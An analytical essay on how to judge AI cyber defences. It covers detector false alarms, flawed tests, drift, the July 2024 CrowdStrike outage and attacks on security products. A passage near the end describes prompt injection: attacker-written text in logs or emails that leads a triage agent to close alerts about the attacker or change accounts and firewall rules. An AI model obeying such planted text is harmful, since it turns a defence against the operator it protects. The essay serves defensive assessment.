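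The AICPA's warning doesn't name Delve, but it helps in judging the company's defence. Clients that follow the same standard will have similar lists of controls, as Delve argues, but the AICPA objects to identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for clients with different risks. If a two-person app developer and a processor of hospital records got the same tests, the auditor didn't consider either client's risks. An independent reviewer could settle which kind of similarity the leaked reports show by examining the audit files behind them.

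### Auditing an AI defence

An AI defence is harder to audit because it keeps changing. A firewall rule stays the same until somebody edits it, and the edit leaves a record. With an AI tool, the vendor may replace the model, the software may keep learning what normal traffic looks like, and the operator may raise the alert threshold to reduce the number of alerts at night. If the vendor updates the tool every month, an auditor who tests it in March has tested one of that year's twelve versions. A Type II report covers a longer period, but the auditor samples records from those months. The records may show that a manager approved each update, but not whether the tool still caught attacks afterwards.

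The auditor usually has little reason to ask what the tool catches. The grid standard CIP-015-1 doesn't set a minimum detection rate, so an operator can show that it complies with its documented process and the tool's settings. An auditor would have no basis in the standard for failing an operator because its tool missed too many attacks.

Yet an auditor who did ask could learn a lot from a small sample, because bad detectors fail often. The best of the five common agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. If a tool missed staged attacks at that rate, and each attack were an independent trial, five attacks would produce at least one miss about 92% of the time (1 − 0.596^5). Small samples are much less useful for distinguishing a good tool from a perfect one. A tool that missed 3.1%, like the improved design, would catch all 25 attacks in a sample of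 that size nearly half the time.

This arithmetic holds only if the attacks are quite different from one another. A tool that misses one attempt to guess passwords will probably miss the next four, so five such attempts test little more than one would.

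## Why the performance of AI defences is hard to judge

An auditor who stages attacks on a network learns how an AI defence performs there, at least for that month. Most buyers have only the vendor's test score. Even an honest score may be a poor guide to performance at a particular plant, partly because of how these tools determine when to raise an alarm.

### How a detector raises an alarm

Suppose a pumping station has 100 sensors. When the pump speeds up, flow and pressure rise, so the readings don't vary independently. Engineers train a model on recordings of normal operation, and it learns to compress each set of 100 readings into a few numbers and then rebuild all 100 from them. This works as long as the readings move together in the usual way. If an attacker speeds up the pump and fakes a normal flow reading, the pattern breaks and the rebuilt readings differ from the reported ones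 by an amount called the reconstruction error. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) reports that most advanced methods for detecting problems in industrial processes use this approach.

Somebody then has to choose a threshold, the error above which the tool raises an alarm. One way is to pick the value that only 0.1% of errors exceed during normal operation. If the plant keeps behaving as it did during training, about 0.1% of normal moments will cause a false alarm. A lower threshold catches subtler attacks but causes more false alarms. The same model could therefore have a detection rate of 60% or 99% depending on the threshold, so a detection rate in a brochure is hard to judge without the false-alarm rate.

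Some detectors also train on labelled examples of attacks. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2024) found in *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* that these detectors need a lot of attack data, which is impractical to record in a working plant. Detectors that train only on normal data avoid this problem, but their settings are hard to choose because the operator has no attacks to tune them against.

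### Ten malicious events in ten million

Suppose a company's network produces 10 million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and ten of them are malicious. The company buys a tool that detects 99% of malicious events and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day, the tool catches 9.9 of the ten malicious events and raises about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is genuine is about one in a thousand:

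(0.99 × 10) ÷ (0.99 × 10 + 0.001 × 9,999,990) ≈ 0.001

Checking every alarm at five minutes each would take about 834 hours a day, the work of more than 100 full-time analysts. A better detection rate would hardly help, because even perfect detection would add only one genuine alarm every ten days on average. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half of the alarms to be genuine.

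The company could raise the threshold or group related alarms into cases, for example by combining all alarms from one computer in the same hour. The table shows both options, using invented figures for the higher threshold's effect on the two rates, the number of alarms per case and the time per case.

| Setting | Malicious events caught | False alarms | Items to check | Hours of checking a day |
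|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.9 of 10 | 10,000 | 10,010 alarms, 5 minutes each | 834 |
| Higher threshold (70% detection, 0.001% false alarms) | 7 of 10 | 100 | 107 alarms, 5 minutes each | 9 |
| Original threshold, 20 alarms to a case | 9.9 of 10 | 10,000 | 500 cases, 10 minutes each | 83 |

The higher threshold saves 99% of the work but misses three of the ten malicious events each day. Those misses matter less if all ten events come from one intruder, because the seven alarms will probably reveal the intrusion anyway. If the events come from ten separate attackers, three of the attackers go undetected.

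Grouping alarms into cases makes individual alarms easier to overlook, even though none are lost. An analyst who opens a case with 19 harmless alarms from a computer known to be noisy may close it without reading the twentieth. An intruder who moves slowly from one computer to the next would also spread the evidence over many cases.

Intrusion researchers have known about this problem, the base-rate fallacy, for more than two decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, cites a measurement at one large organisation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. That is ten times worse than in the invented example. Such measurements are scarce, since earlier work on excessive alerts relied mostly on user studies, according to Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or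 Benign Triggers?*

People also get worse at judging alarms when few of them are genuine. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which one group trained on alarms that were 52% genuine and another on alarms that were 12% genuine. When both groups then judged the same kind of mixture, the 12% group caught fewer attacks and raised more false alarms. In *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024), an interview study about faults rather than attacks, three participants said that false alarms had led them to ignore their detector's emails. A tool that detects 99% of attacks in the laboratory can therefore be useless in a control room where nobody reads its messages.

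False alarms take much less time to check when the detector reads a plant's sensors. A detector that judges all the readings together every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms, or 15 minutes of checking. The same rate meant 834 hours of checking on the company network. A buyer can't interpret a false-alarm rate without knowing how many decisions the tool makes in a day.

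### Flaws in the tests

Researchers often test industrial detectors on public datasets of recorded traffic or sensor readings with the attacks marked. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 earlier studies, nearly all of them surveys, and found 83 such datasets. Only 13 came from working systems, and most of the rest from laboratories and simulations. Only seven followed an attack from the first intrusion to the disruption of equipment. None clearly included data taken directly from field devices, the sensors and valves that touch the physical process. None of the 18 studies reported testing a detector on a continuous stream of data, which is how an operator would use it.

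Near-copies of test attacks in the training data can also inflate a detector's score. Software that guesses passwords, for example, may produce thousands of nearly identical records. If a researcher shuffles all the records before setting some aside for testing, near-copies will end up in both sets. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) cites an earlier study that reported 100% accuracy with this kind of split. Campos repeated typical experiments on widely used network datasets, first with shuffled records and then with each attack campaign kept entirely out of training until the test. The comparison showed that shuffling had often inflated the scores. Under the stricter method, detectors that only had to tell attacks from normal traffic often still did acceptably overall, but those that had to name the type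 of attack frequently missed the rarer types.

Kampourakis and colleagues describe a similar error, in which some researchers choose the threshold that gives the best result on the test data. An operator can't do this because it has no labelled data on future attacks.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the data. *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (Lenz, Raab and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of preparing sensor readings for a detector, and the best one depended on the metric. With one of them, the detector was 77% accurate but detected almost none of the moments under attack. Accuracy counts every correct decision, so if three-quarters of a recording is normal, a detector that never raises an alarm is 75% accurate. Common metrics also ignore delay. If an attack lasts an hour, a detector that flags only the last 30 minutes can get the same score as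 one that flags only the first 30, although the early alarm might save the equipment. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* points out that buyers cannot tell which metric a vendor optimised for.

### Moving a detector to another plant

Even a careful test of an AI defence is evidence only of how it performs where researchers tested it. *Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2022) listed differences between physical processes as a major obstacle to detection. Newer studies show that these differences can have a large effect on performance.

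Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained four small models on traffic from one industrial network and tested them on two others without retraining. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are genuine and has a maximum of 1. All four models scored about 0.97 on the original network, 0.18 to 0.28 on the second and 0.09 to 0.13 on the third. One model detected 98% of the attacks on the third network, but only by flagging about 99% of all traffic.

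The models had learned a shortcut. For one of them, the strongest sign of an attack was a missing destination port, the number that identifies which program on a computer a message is for. The port was missing from 40.5% of attack records on the original network but from fewer than 1% on the others. Hakim and colleagues also found that the usual practice of testing on equal numbers of attack and normal records hid many false alarms.

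The test was harsh, however, because the models could use only the few simple features that all three datasets shared, and one dataset lacked some of those. Commercial products would usually have more features to use, and many also relearn what is normal at each new site. Retraining on the second network helped some of Hakim and colleagues' models a great deal and one not at all, but it required labelled attacks from that network.

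The most relevant test for products that relearn at each site is in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026), from Argonne, a US national laboratory. Blakely trained 11 detectors on normal data from a simulated chemical plant, and again on data from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely then inserted the same kinds of disturbance into both sets of recordings, such as a slowly drifting sensor or small setpoint changes that looked like an operator's work. Every detector had a limit of 0.1% false alarms.

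When a sensor drifted, the better of the two neural networks on the simulator flagged every disturbed moment, while the better one on the real facility flagged 10%. For an artificial oscillation in the flow, the best of the simpler statistical methods flagged 100% on the simulator and 6% on the real facility. A detector that flags only one disturbed moment in ten may still alert staff to the attack, so these figures understate how many disturbances people would notice. The two processes also differ in other ways besides one being simulated, so the study can't show how much of the gap is due to simulation.

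The detectors' ranking carried over only roughly, but better than their detection rates did. An operator could therefore use published comparisons to shortlist products, but not to predict how many attacks any of them will catch.

A detector can also get worse at the plant where it was trained, because the plant changes after training. This is called drift, and CISA and its partner agencies list it among the risks of AI in operational technology. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, measured it with five detectors on data from SWaT, a small water treatment plant built for research. For each detector, they set an error score threshold meant to flag 1% of normal moments. On later recordings, four of the detectors flagged between 78% and 80% of normal moments. The fifth, which derives rules about the process from normal operation, flagged 1.3%.

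Shi and colleagues then tried updating the detectors' baseline for normal behaviour as new data came in. This improved performance in four of 15 combinations of detector and dataset and worsened it in the other 11, sometimes only slightly. An update during an attack can cause the detector to treat the attack as normal. Using a simple check to decide where to update worked better on average than always or never updating, but the check used the whole recording, including data an operator wouldn't have yet.

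New equipment can cause the same problem. Lenz and colleagues simulated a plant whose devices exchanged messages first by cable and then over a disturbed wireless link. The average gap between messages stayed about the same, but the gaps varied about four times as much on two of the three links. A detector that treats irregular timing as a sign of attack could raise false alarms whenever the radio signal is poor.

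### Where detectors have worked

Detection tools can still work. In Blakely's test on the real facility, the best statistical method flagged every disturbed moment for seven of the nine disturbances, with about three false alarms a day. These methods are much simpler than neural networks, and process engineers were using some of them in the early 1990s. However, the best method could differ from one disturbance to the next, so an operator might have to run several side by side and accept more false alarms. All the detectors missed an attacker who replayed earlier readings in place of live ones, presumably because those readings had been normal when the plant recorded them. Blakely cautions that the facility ran steadily almost throughout, and expects neural networks to do better in plants that often start up, shut down or change products.

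Some methods transfer well. *IPAL* (2021) tested existing detectors on data from industrial systems that their designers hadn't used. One had very good detection rates with a new process and protocol, and a simple timing method did better on the realistic data than it had in an artificial test. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey, found that tools combining learned baselines with signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks, consistently did better in published evaluations than either approach alone.

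The most impressive result comes from an office network. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) built a model that combines the many weak alerts from an organisation's existing security tools into a few strong ones. At an enterprise with more than 50,000 employees, it identified all 592 known attacks and raised only two false alarms. More than 99 in 100 of its alarms were genuine, compared with one in a thousand at the invented company. The model can't find attacks that none of the other tools noticed, so the 592 exclude any such attacks. The result shows that a learning tool can solve much of the base-rate problem when somebody builds and checks it on the network it will protect.

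### Language models that search for flaws

The evidence on language models is mostly less precise. In 2026 the FCA asked UK financial firms how they were using the most advanced models for security. The firms mainly used them to search their own software for vulnerabilities. They said that without the right support a model can swamp staff with results that are "technically possible but difficult to validate", which makes them hard to rank or fix.

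For instance, a model might report that a payment program crashes when a customer's name is longer than 200 characters. The report could be correct but irrelevant if an earlier program shortens every name to 40 characters. Somebody who knows both programs has to work that out, then do the same for hundreds of other findings.

The firms also reported that the models found weaknesses quickly and could show how an attacker might combine several seemingly minor flaws into a serious attack. Even where experts rejected a substantial proportion of the findings, the genuine ones put considerable pressure on the teams that had to fix them. The review gives no counts, so readers can't tell what proportion of the findings were wrong.

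The firms said the benefit depended less on the model than on the "harness" around it, much as with the triage agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026), an article drawn from an industry forum, defines the harness as the tools, workflows, controls, data and operating environment that surround a model. The harness determines what the model can read, what it does, who checks its output and where the findings go. In one design the article describes, several AI agents each specialise in one type of flaw, then compare and check their findings before a person sees them. Forum members found that this reduced low-value work for engineers.

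A good harness also needs information about the organisation, such as source code, lists of equipment and descriptions of existing defences. The more a firm provides, the more useful the findings are likely to be, and the more an attacker would gain by compromising the tool. The Bank of England suggests excluding the most sensitive material and using isolated test environments. A vendor's demonstration in which the model had full access to a well-documented program may therefore not show how well the tool will perform for a bank whose lawyers withhold some of this information.

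Vulnerability findings are easier to check than alarms because a flaw stays in the software until somebody fixes it. Staff can try to exploit it on a test copy to settle whether it is real, whereas the unusual event that set off an alarm has passed by the time anybody investigates. Given enough expert time, a firm can therefore measure how many of a model's findings are wrong, but it can't easily measure how many flaws the model missed.

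Language models have also been tested as anomaly detectors, with poor results. Lenz and colleagues hoped that a model's general reasoning would mean operators didn't have to choose settings. Monitoring the whole SWaT plant needed more memory than their 96-gigabyte machine had. When they gave the model one part of the plant at a time, it raised alerts almost constantly in every part but one, and they couldn't tell why. The experiment was exploratory, and a better harness or a newer model might do much better.

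### Three kinds of opacity

Calling an AI defence opaque can mean that nobody can tell why the model raised a particular alarm, that the vendor keeps its data and test methods secret, or that nobody has tested the tool on the operator's own systems. The last of these is the biggest problem for an operator.

The performance of AI defences can be hard to judge even without vendor secrecy. Blakely's study describes each detector's method and settings, and several of the methods are simple enough for an engineer to follow by hand. Yet no one who had only the simulator's results could have known that detection of the flow oscillation would fall from 100% to 6% on the real facility. Full disclosure from a vendor would make its score more credible, but the score would still measure performance at a different plant.

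Suppose an operator understands nothing about how an AI defence tool works, but in a trial on the operator's own network the tool raised four false alarms a day and caught 17 of 20 staged attacks. The operator can still work out how many staff it needs and compare the tool with a cheaper product.

One good objection to this ranking is that a trial covers only the attacks that testers think of, whereas an engineer who understands the model can sometimes predict a blind spot. One of Blakely's detectors reacted only to how quickly readings changed. Anyone who knew this could have predicted that it would miss an attacker who shifted a sensor's readings by a constant amount, because the differences between successive readings stay the same. The detector did no better than chance on that disturbance. This is a reason to prefer a simple model when it performs about as well as a complicated one.

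Once a tool has been bought, staff also need to know what caused an alarm so that they can act on it. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) explains that detectors based on machine learning generally don't identify which sensor or valve an attacker manipulated. *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people who protect industrial systems and found that they often struggled to diagnose alarms. A tool that points to a particular pump would be much more useful to an operator deciding whether to stop a production line. But if the tool raises 500 alarms a night, nobody will have time to read the explanations, so the false-alarm rate still matters more.

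Vendor secrecy matters mainly because a trial goes out of date when the vendor replaces the model or changes the threshold. Customers who aren't told about the change won't know to test again. The Bank of England notes that some products may use several models, so a customer may not even know which model it tested.

An operator can measure a tool's false alarm rate without staging any attacks. It can run the tool on a copy of its network traffic or sensor readings for a month and count the alarms without sending them to the control room. If the tool raises about three false alarms a day, the month will produce about 90, enough to estimate the daily rate to within roughly a fifth. Measuring detection is harder, because operators don't want to attack a working plant. Blakely's method of inserting disturbances into recordings avoids that risk, but it doesn't test the tool against an attacker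 who studies it and adapts.

Interviewees in the 2025 study by Fung and colleagues had little trust in vendors' technology. The researchers recommend interactive pilot projects to make AI tools more trusted and more effective. A pilot that covers a plant's seasonal changes takes months.

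## How a defensive tool adds ways in

A defensive tool has flaws like any other software and often has more access to the operator's computers than any employee does. A pilot test measures how many false alarms the tool raises and how many staged attacks it catches, but not what an attacker could do with the tool itself.

### Access, updates, data and links

Security software has to watch other programs and stop harmful ones, so it needs wide privileges. On Windows computers, many products run partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware directly. A crash in the kernel stops the whole computer, whereas Windows can close an ordinary program that crashes and keep running. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives the company's reasons for accepting this risk. From the kernel, its security agent can see every program start, block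 malicious files as they reach the disk, and load early enough to be running before most malware.

An attacker who takes over a defensive tool gains the tool's access to the systems it protects. The console that staff use to manage the tool is an even better target, because it can send commands to thousands of machines at once. An attacker could use the feature that isolates an infected laptop to isolate every workstation in a control room. If a sensor only receives copies of network traffic and has no connection back into the plant, an attacker who takes it over can read the traffic but can't stop a pump.

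A security tool's updates give its vendor a permanent route into customers' computers. They have to arrive quickly for the tool to detect new malware. But an attacker who breaks into the vendor can use the same route, much as the SolarWinds intruders did in 2020. Testing every update before installing it makes an operator safer from bad updates but more exposed to new attacks in the meantime.

Many AI defences also send data to the vendor. CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to protect engineering data in particular, such as network diagrams, equipment lists and records of the order in which machines operate, because attackers can use it for years. A single pressure reading is much less useful to them, but a model trained on months of readings may retain patterns that reveal how the plant works. If a vendor held network plans for 300 power companies, one break-in could give attackers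 all 300. Some data probably leaves operators even if they buy no AI tools, given how many Australian managers reported that staff were using public ones.

A defensive tool that learns from plant data needs a connection to it. Suppose a water company keeps its control network separate from its office network, then installs an analysis server in the office that logs in to the plant's database every minute. An intruder who reaches that server now has a working login to the control network, which no office computer had before. The agencies recommend one-way transfers, in which the plant sends out a copy of its data and nothing can come back. This closes the new route, but it also prevents the tool from stopping an attack inside the plant by itself.

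Some control equipment now comes with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. CISA and its partners suggest asking vendors whether a product can run without that connection, and writing into the contract that the operator can switch the AI features off.

### The outage of July 2024

A defensive tool's privileges and fast updates can cause widespread failures even without an attacker. On 19 July 2024, an update to Falcon, CrowdStrike's endpoint detection product, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run essential services.

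CrowdStrike updates its Falcon security agent in two ways. It occasionally releases a new version of the program, which includes its machine-learning models. Between versions, it sends out small files of patterns that describe suspicious behaviour, so that the agent can recognise new attacks without a new version. In February 2024, a new version added the ability to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. The definition of the patterns for these attacks had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

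The mismatch did no harm for five months. Every pattern that CrowdStrike sent out accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read a value for it. The company's tests, including a set of 12 automated cases, also accepted anything in that field. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two new patterns, one of which required a specific value there. The program looked for a 21st value, read past the end of its list into other memory, and crashed Windows. Because the agent loads early when a computer starts, restarting the machine often led to another crash.

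CrowdStrike's program for checking pattern files wrongly assumed that the agent would supply 21 values. The company also didn't release the file to a small group of customers first. If it had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 computers would have failed.

Certification didn't catch the error either. Each new version of the Windows agent goes through a Microsoft certification programme, and CrowdStrike runs those tests with the pattern files that exist at the time. The faulty file was created after the latest certification, so an auditor could have learned about the program from the certificate, but not about the file that made it crash.

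The patterns behind the CrowdStrike outage were rules, not AI. CrowdStrike describes them as separate from its AI models, which ship with each new version of the program and so go through the slower, more thorough release process. The outage still shows what can happen when any product with high privileges receives fast, lightly tested updates. An AI tool that runs on the vendor's servers may be more exposed to this problem, because the vendor can replace the model without sending customers anything to test, but a fault in a remote tool is much less likely to crash the customer's computers.

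Repairs were slow partly because many of the people making them were locked out of their own machines. Microsoft published instructions for fixing computers by hand and assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its usual number of Windows agents were back online by the afternoon of 29 July, ten days after the outage began.

*CrowdStrike Outage Is Another Warning for Banks* (Davies, 2024) reported that the outage caused hours of disruption for banks, fund managers and stock exchanges, including problems at Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase. In *Why the CrowdStrike bug hit banks hard*, Patrick McKenzie, a writer on financial infrastructure, describes trying and failing to withdraw a large sum in cash from three Chicago banks to pay building contractors. At one, the tellers couldn't help, and the cash machine worked but flagged the withdrawal as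 possible fraud. The web page for clearing the flag apparently ran on a server that had also crashed. Some other branches ran out of banknotes because they were serving other banks' customers. Phone apps and card payments kept working, so many people in the city hardly noticed the outage. Most bank services had returned by Monday, three days after the crash.

Parametrix (2024), a company that models and insures cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Health care lost the most, at $1.94 billion, followed by banking at $1.15 billion. The average loss was $143 million for an airline and $6 million for a manufacturer. Parametrix made these rough estimates five days after the event, but rounding can't explain the gap between airlines and manufacturers. An airline that can't check in passengers loses the day's income, while a factory may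 keep running on separate machines.

The effects were milder for British financial firms. According to the FCA's review *CrowdStrike outage*, no part of the industry was affected more than the others, and consumers came to little harm. Firms that already knew which computers their most important services depended on could restore those computers first.

### Did bank examiners spread the software?

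McKenzie argues that American regulators helped put Falcon on so many bank computers, though he doesn't think they ordered it. On his account, bank examiners work from a handbook that tells banks to consider various measures against malware. A bank hires consultants to write the risk analysis that examiners will want to see. The consultants recommend endpoint monitoring because it readily answers the malware questions, and CrowdStrike's sales staff have documents showing which of the examiners' concerns their product meets. Once the bank owns the product, somebody has to find every computer without it. "Your regulator will effectively demand that you do it," McKenzie writes. *Talking to the Bank of England about systemic risk and systems engineering* (McKenzie, 2025) repeats the argument that guidance unintentionally left banks dependent on the same software.

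If McKenzie is right, the outage is a real case of the first two steps in the suspected chain, in which a rule prompts a bank to buy a tool and the bank buys it largely to satisfy the examiner. He describes compliance work first-hand, but he names no bank that bought Falcon for this reason.

The handbook supports only part of his argument. The FFIEC (2016), a council of US banking regulators, gives 12 methods that banks should consider against malware, including lists of permitted programs, separated networks, fewer privileges for users, and staff training. A bank could adopt most of these without buying an endpoint product, and the FFIEC names no vendor. Two of the methods, watching for anomalous activity and watching for unauthorised software, fit endpoint monitoring closely.

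The same FFIEC handbook also tells banks to test patches on an isolated system before installing them on working computers, advice that could have limited the damage. Banks didn't get that chance with the July file, because CrowdStrike treated pattern files as data rather than software and sent them straight to the machines. After the outage, it gave customers more control over when and where the files arrive. So a bank could follow the guidance on malware by buying a product whose design undermined the guidance on patches. An examiner who asked about each subject separately might well have accepted both answers.

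If examiners were the main reason banks bought CrowdStrike's products, banks should have bought them much more often than firms that no bank examiner visits. Customer numbers allow a rough test. Award notices in SC Magazine, a trade publication, list as customers 14 of the world's 20 largest banks, seven of the ten largest energy companies, five of the ten largest health providers and 63 of the 100 largest US companies. By these figures, which probably come from CrowdStrike, banks were customers as often as energy firms and only slightly more often than large companies in general. A later notice in SC Magazine lists 15 of the top 20 US banks (75%) and 271 of the 500 largest US companies (54%), but the top banks are also much bigger than the typical company in the 500.

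Airlines are further evidence of this. According to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024), the outage hit every airline among the 500 largest US companies but only about three-quarters of the top banks. Bank examiners played no part in the airlines' choice. McKenzie could reply that airlines, hospitals and energy companies all have security rules of their own, and that consultants turn those rules into similar lists of products to buy. The customer numbers are not enough to refute this broader argument, because they don't include a large, unregulated industry for comparison.

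Size is a simpler explanation. A company with 50,000 computers can't watch them all by hand and can afford software to do it. McKenzie accepts that there are good security reasons for endpoint monitoring, and he credits CrowdStrike's dominance in industries close to government partly to determined selling. Schneier on Security's *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* blames market incentives instead. On this view, companies build fragile systems because failure costs them too little: share prices recover, fines are small, lawsuits settle and insurance covers some of the loss. The insurance part looks weak here, since Parametrix expected insurers to pay only 10% to 20% of the largest companies' losses. The rest fits well, because it also covers the airlines.

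The examiners' expectations probably explain why a bank puts this kind of product on nearly every computer it owns, including tellers' workstations. They explain much less about why so many banks chose the same product. Purchase dates would help show how much the expectations mattered. The FFIEC issued its booklet in September 2016, so if it had a large effect, US banks' purchases of endpoint security software should have jumped in the following years compared with those of similar banks abroad.

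### Attacks on security products

Defensive products bring a risk of attack as well as accidents, because attackers look for flaws in them. Some of these flaws are zero-days, which attackers exploit before the vendor has released a fix. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's latest yearly review of zero-days, recorded 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. In 2025, 43 were in products that organisations buy, the highest number so far, and 21 of those were in security and networking products.

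Nearly a quarter of the zero-days Google tracked were in products that organisations use to connect and protect their networks. The flaws were often basic. Charrier and colleagues found that products commonly failed to check incoming data or fully verify a user's permissions. Government-backed spying groups were especially interested in these products, and just over half of the zero-days Google traced to these groups were in security appliances and devices at the edge of a network.

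These figures show that attackers seek out defensive products, but not how dangerous a particular product is. Google groups firewalls and remote-access gateways with ordinary routers and doesn't count AI products separately. The review counts flaws rather than victims, so one flaw could have affected a few organisations or thousands. There is also no count of how many such products are in use, so nobody can calculate the risk per product. Google's researchers think their figure for edge devices is too low, because most of these devices can't run endpoint detection, so intrusions there are harder to spot.

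If attackers prefer devices that can't run endpoint detection, that is also good evidence in favour of defences, because the software is probably hindering them on devices that can run it.

An AI defence's exposure to attack depends on where the operator puts it. A firewall has to face the internet, so anyone can probe it for flaws. A sensor deep inside a power station, with no route in from outside, is much harder to reach. But if that sensor sends its data to an analysis service with a public login page, attackers can probe that page as easily as they can probe a firewall.

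### Weaknesses specific to AI

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text. A triage agent that investigates an alert may read emails, file names and records of web requests, some of which the attacker wrote. If that text contains an instruction, the model may follow it. CISA and its partners list this attack, called prompt injection, among the risks unique to AI systems. A conventional filter isn't vulnerable to it because it compares text with patterns and doesn't interpret it.

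The damage depends on what the agent can do. If it can only read logs and close alerts, planted text might cause it to close the alert about the attacker. If it can also unlock accounts or change firewall rules, the attacker could use it to do those things. An operator can limit the harm by giving the agent few permissions and having a person check a sample of the alerts it closes. The stricter triage design that Tsegai and colleagues built might also help, though all of its agents ran on the same model, so planted text that misleads one might mislead the others.

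The blind spots that Blakely's tests and others found in detectors can hide an attacker but don't let one in, so they matter mainly to an operator that has reduced its other checks because it trusts the tool. CISA and its partners warn that staff who depend on AI in this way may miss what it misses, and may lose the skills they need to run the equipment when the AI fails.

The software around a model can also give attackers a way in. Attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a program that companies use to connect their own software to language models. An AI defence built on a component like that would contain the malicious code too, and the operator might not know the component was there. The agencies therefore advise operators to ask vendors for a list of the software in each product and for details of where its models run. They also want vendors to tell customers about any signs they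 find that the AI could give improper advice or act inappropriately, even when there is no conventional flaw to report.

There is very little public evidence that attackers have broken into an infrastructure operator through an AI defence. Guidance from CISA and its partners describes the routes as risks but cites no such breach. In the breaches at Target, Capita and Change Healthcare, attackers got in by other routes. Still, the lack of published cases is weak evidence that none have happened. AI agents are new in security work, investigators can't always establish how an intruder got in, and an operator has little reason to disclose that its own defence let the intruder in.

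The agencies also advise operators to set a performance threshold for the AI in advance and to return the plant to conventional automation or manual control if the AI falls below it. They recommend giving the AI its own identity in the logs, distinct from those of staff and ordinary machines. Otherwise, an investigator looking into a changed setting can't tell whether an engineer, the AI or an intruder using the AI's account changed it.

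### Does the benefit outweigh the risk?

These tools may still be worth buying despite the risks described above. Intrusions are common, while catastrophic failures through a security product are rare, so a tool that stops a fair share of intrusions should reduce risk overall, even with the exposure it adds. This argument is sound if the numbers are right, and a hypothetical example shows which numbers matter.

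Suppose an operator has a 20% chance of a serious intrusion each year, and each would cost it €50 million. An AI defence stops 30% of the intrusions that would otherwise succeed, which cuts the yearly chance from 20% to 14%. The benefit is therefore worth an average of €3 million a year:

0.20 × 0.30 × €50 million = €3 million

Suppose also that the tool has a 2% chance each year of causing a €100 million failure, either because an attacker gets in through it or because an update stops the operator's systems. That costs an average of €2 million a year:

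0.02 × €100 million = €2 million

Before licence and staffing costs, the tool has a net benefit of €1 million a year. It would break even if the chance of a failure through the tool were 3% (€3 million ÷ €100 million). If those costs were €0.5 million a year, the break-even chance would fall to 2.5%.

The margin is narrow, and a hasty purchase narrows it in two ways. Skipping the pilot may leave an operator with a tool that suits its network badly and stops fewer intrusions, and connecting the tool carelessly raises the chance of a failure. The table compares the original example with a hasty purchase of the same tool and with a sensor that only watches copied traffic. All figures are invented, and amounts are in millions of euros a year.

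| | Share of intrusions stopped | Yearly chance of a €100 million failure | Benefit | Cost of added exposure | Net benefit before price | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30% | 2% | 3.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 | 3% |
| Hasty purchase | 10% | 4% | 1.0 | 4.0 | −3.0 | 1% |
| Watching sensor | 20% | 0.5% | 2.0 | 0.5 | +1.5 | 2% |

The sensor stops fewer intrusions than the tool in the original example, but it is the better choice overall because it can do so little harm. A buyer who compared only detection rates would choose the tool instead.

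The break-even chance of failure depends on the size of the loss, which varies widely. If a failure cost $44 million, roughly the average loss that Parametrix estimated for the July 2024 outage, a tool that brought in $3 million a year would break even at about a 7% annual chance of failure, or one failure every 15 years. At the average airline's loss of $143 million, the figure is about 2%, or one failure every 48 years. These comparisons are crude, since a bigger company would also lose more to an intrusion, but they suggest that operators whose services stop as soon as their computers do have the most reason to worry about the tool's own failures.

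Nobody has good figures for the 2%. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is a single event, which isn't enough to estimate how often such outages happen, and choosing CrowdStrike as the example because it failed would make security products look worse than they are. The benefit figures are also uncertain, since a cheaper measure such as multi-factor authentication might stop some of the same intrusions.

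### One failure at many operators

The calculation so far treats each operator separately, but many buy from the same few suppliers. CrowdStrike had only about 15% of the security software market in 2023, but 298 of the 500 largest US companies were customers, according to Firstpost's *Fortune 500 companies lost at least $5.4 billion because of CrowdStrike outage* (2024). A regulator looking only at market share would have missed how concentrated the risk was.

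Suppose 100 operators each face the 2% yearly chance of failure. If they all use different tools that fail independently, about two operators will have a failure in an average year, and the chance of ten or more in the same year is about one in 29,000. If they all use the same tool and any failure hits everyone, the average is still two failures a year, but all 100 operators fail together about once every 50 years.

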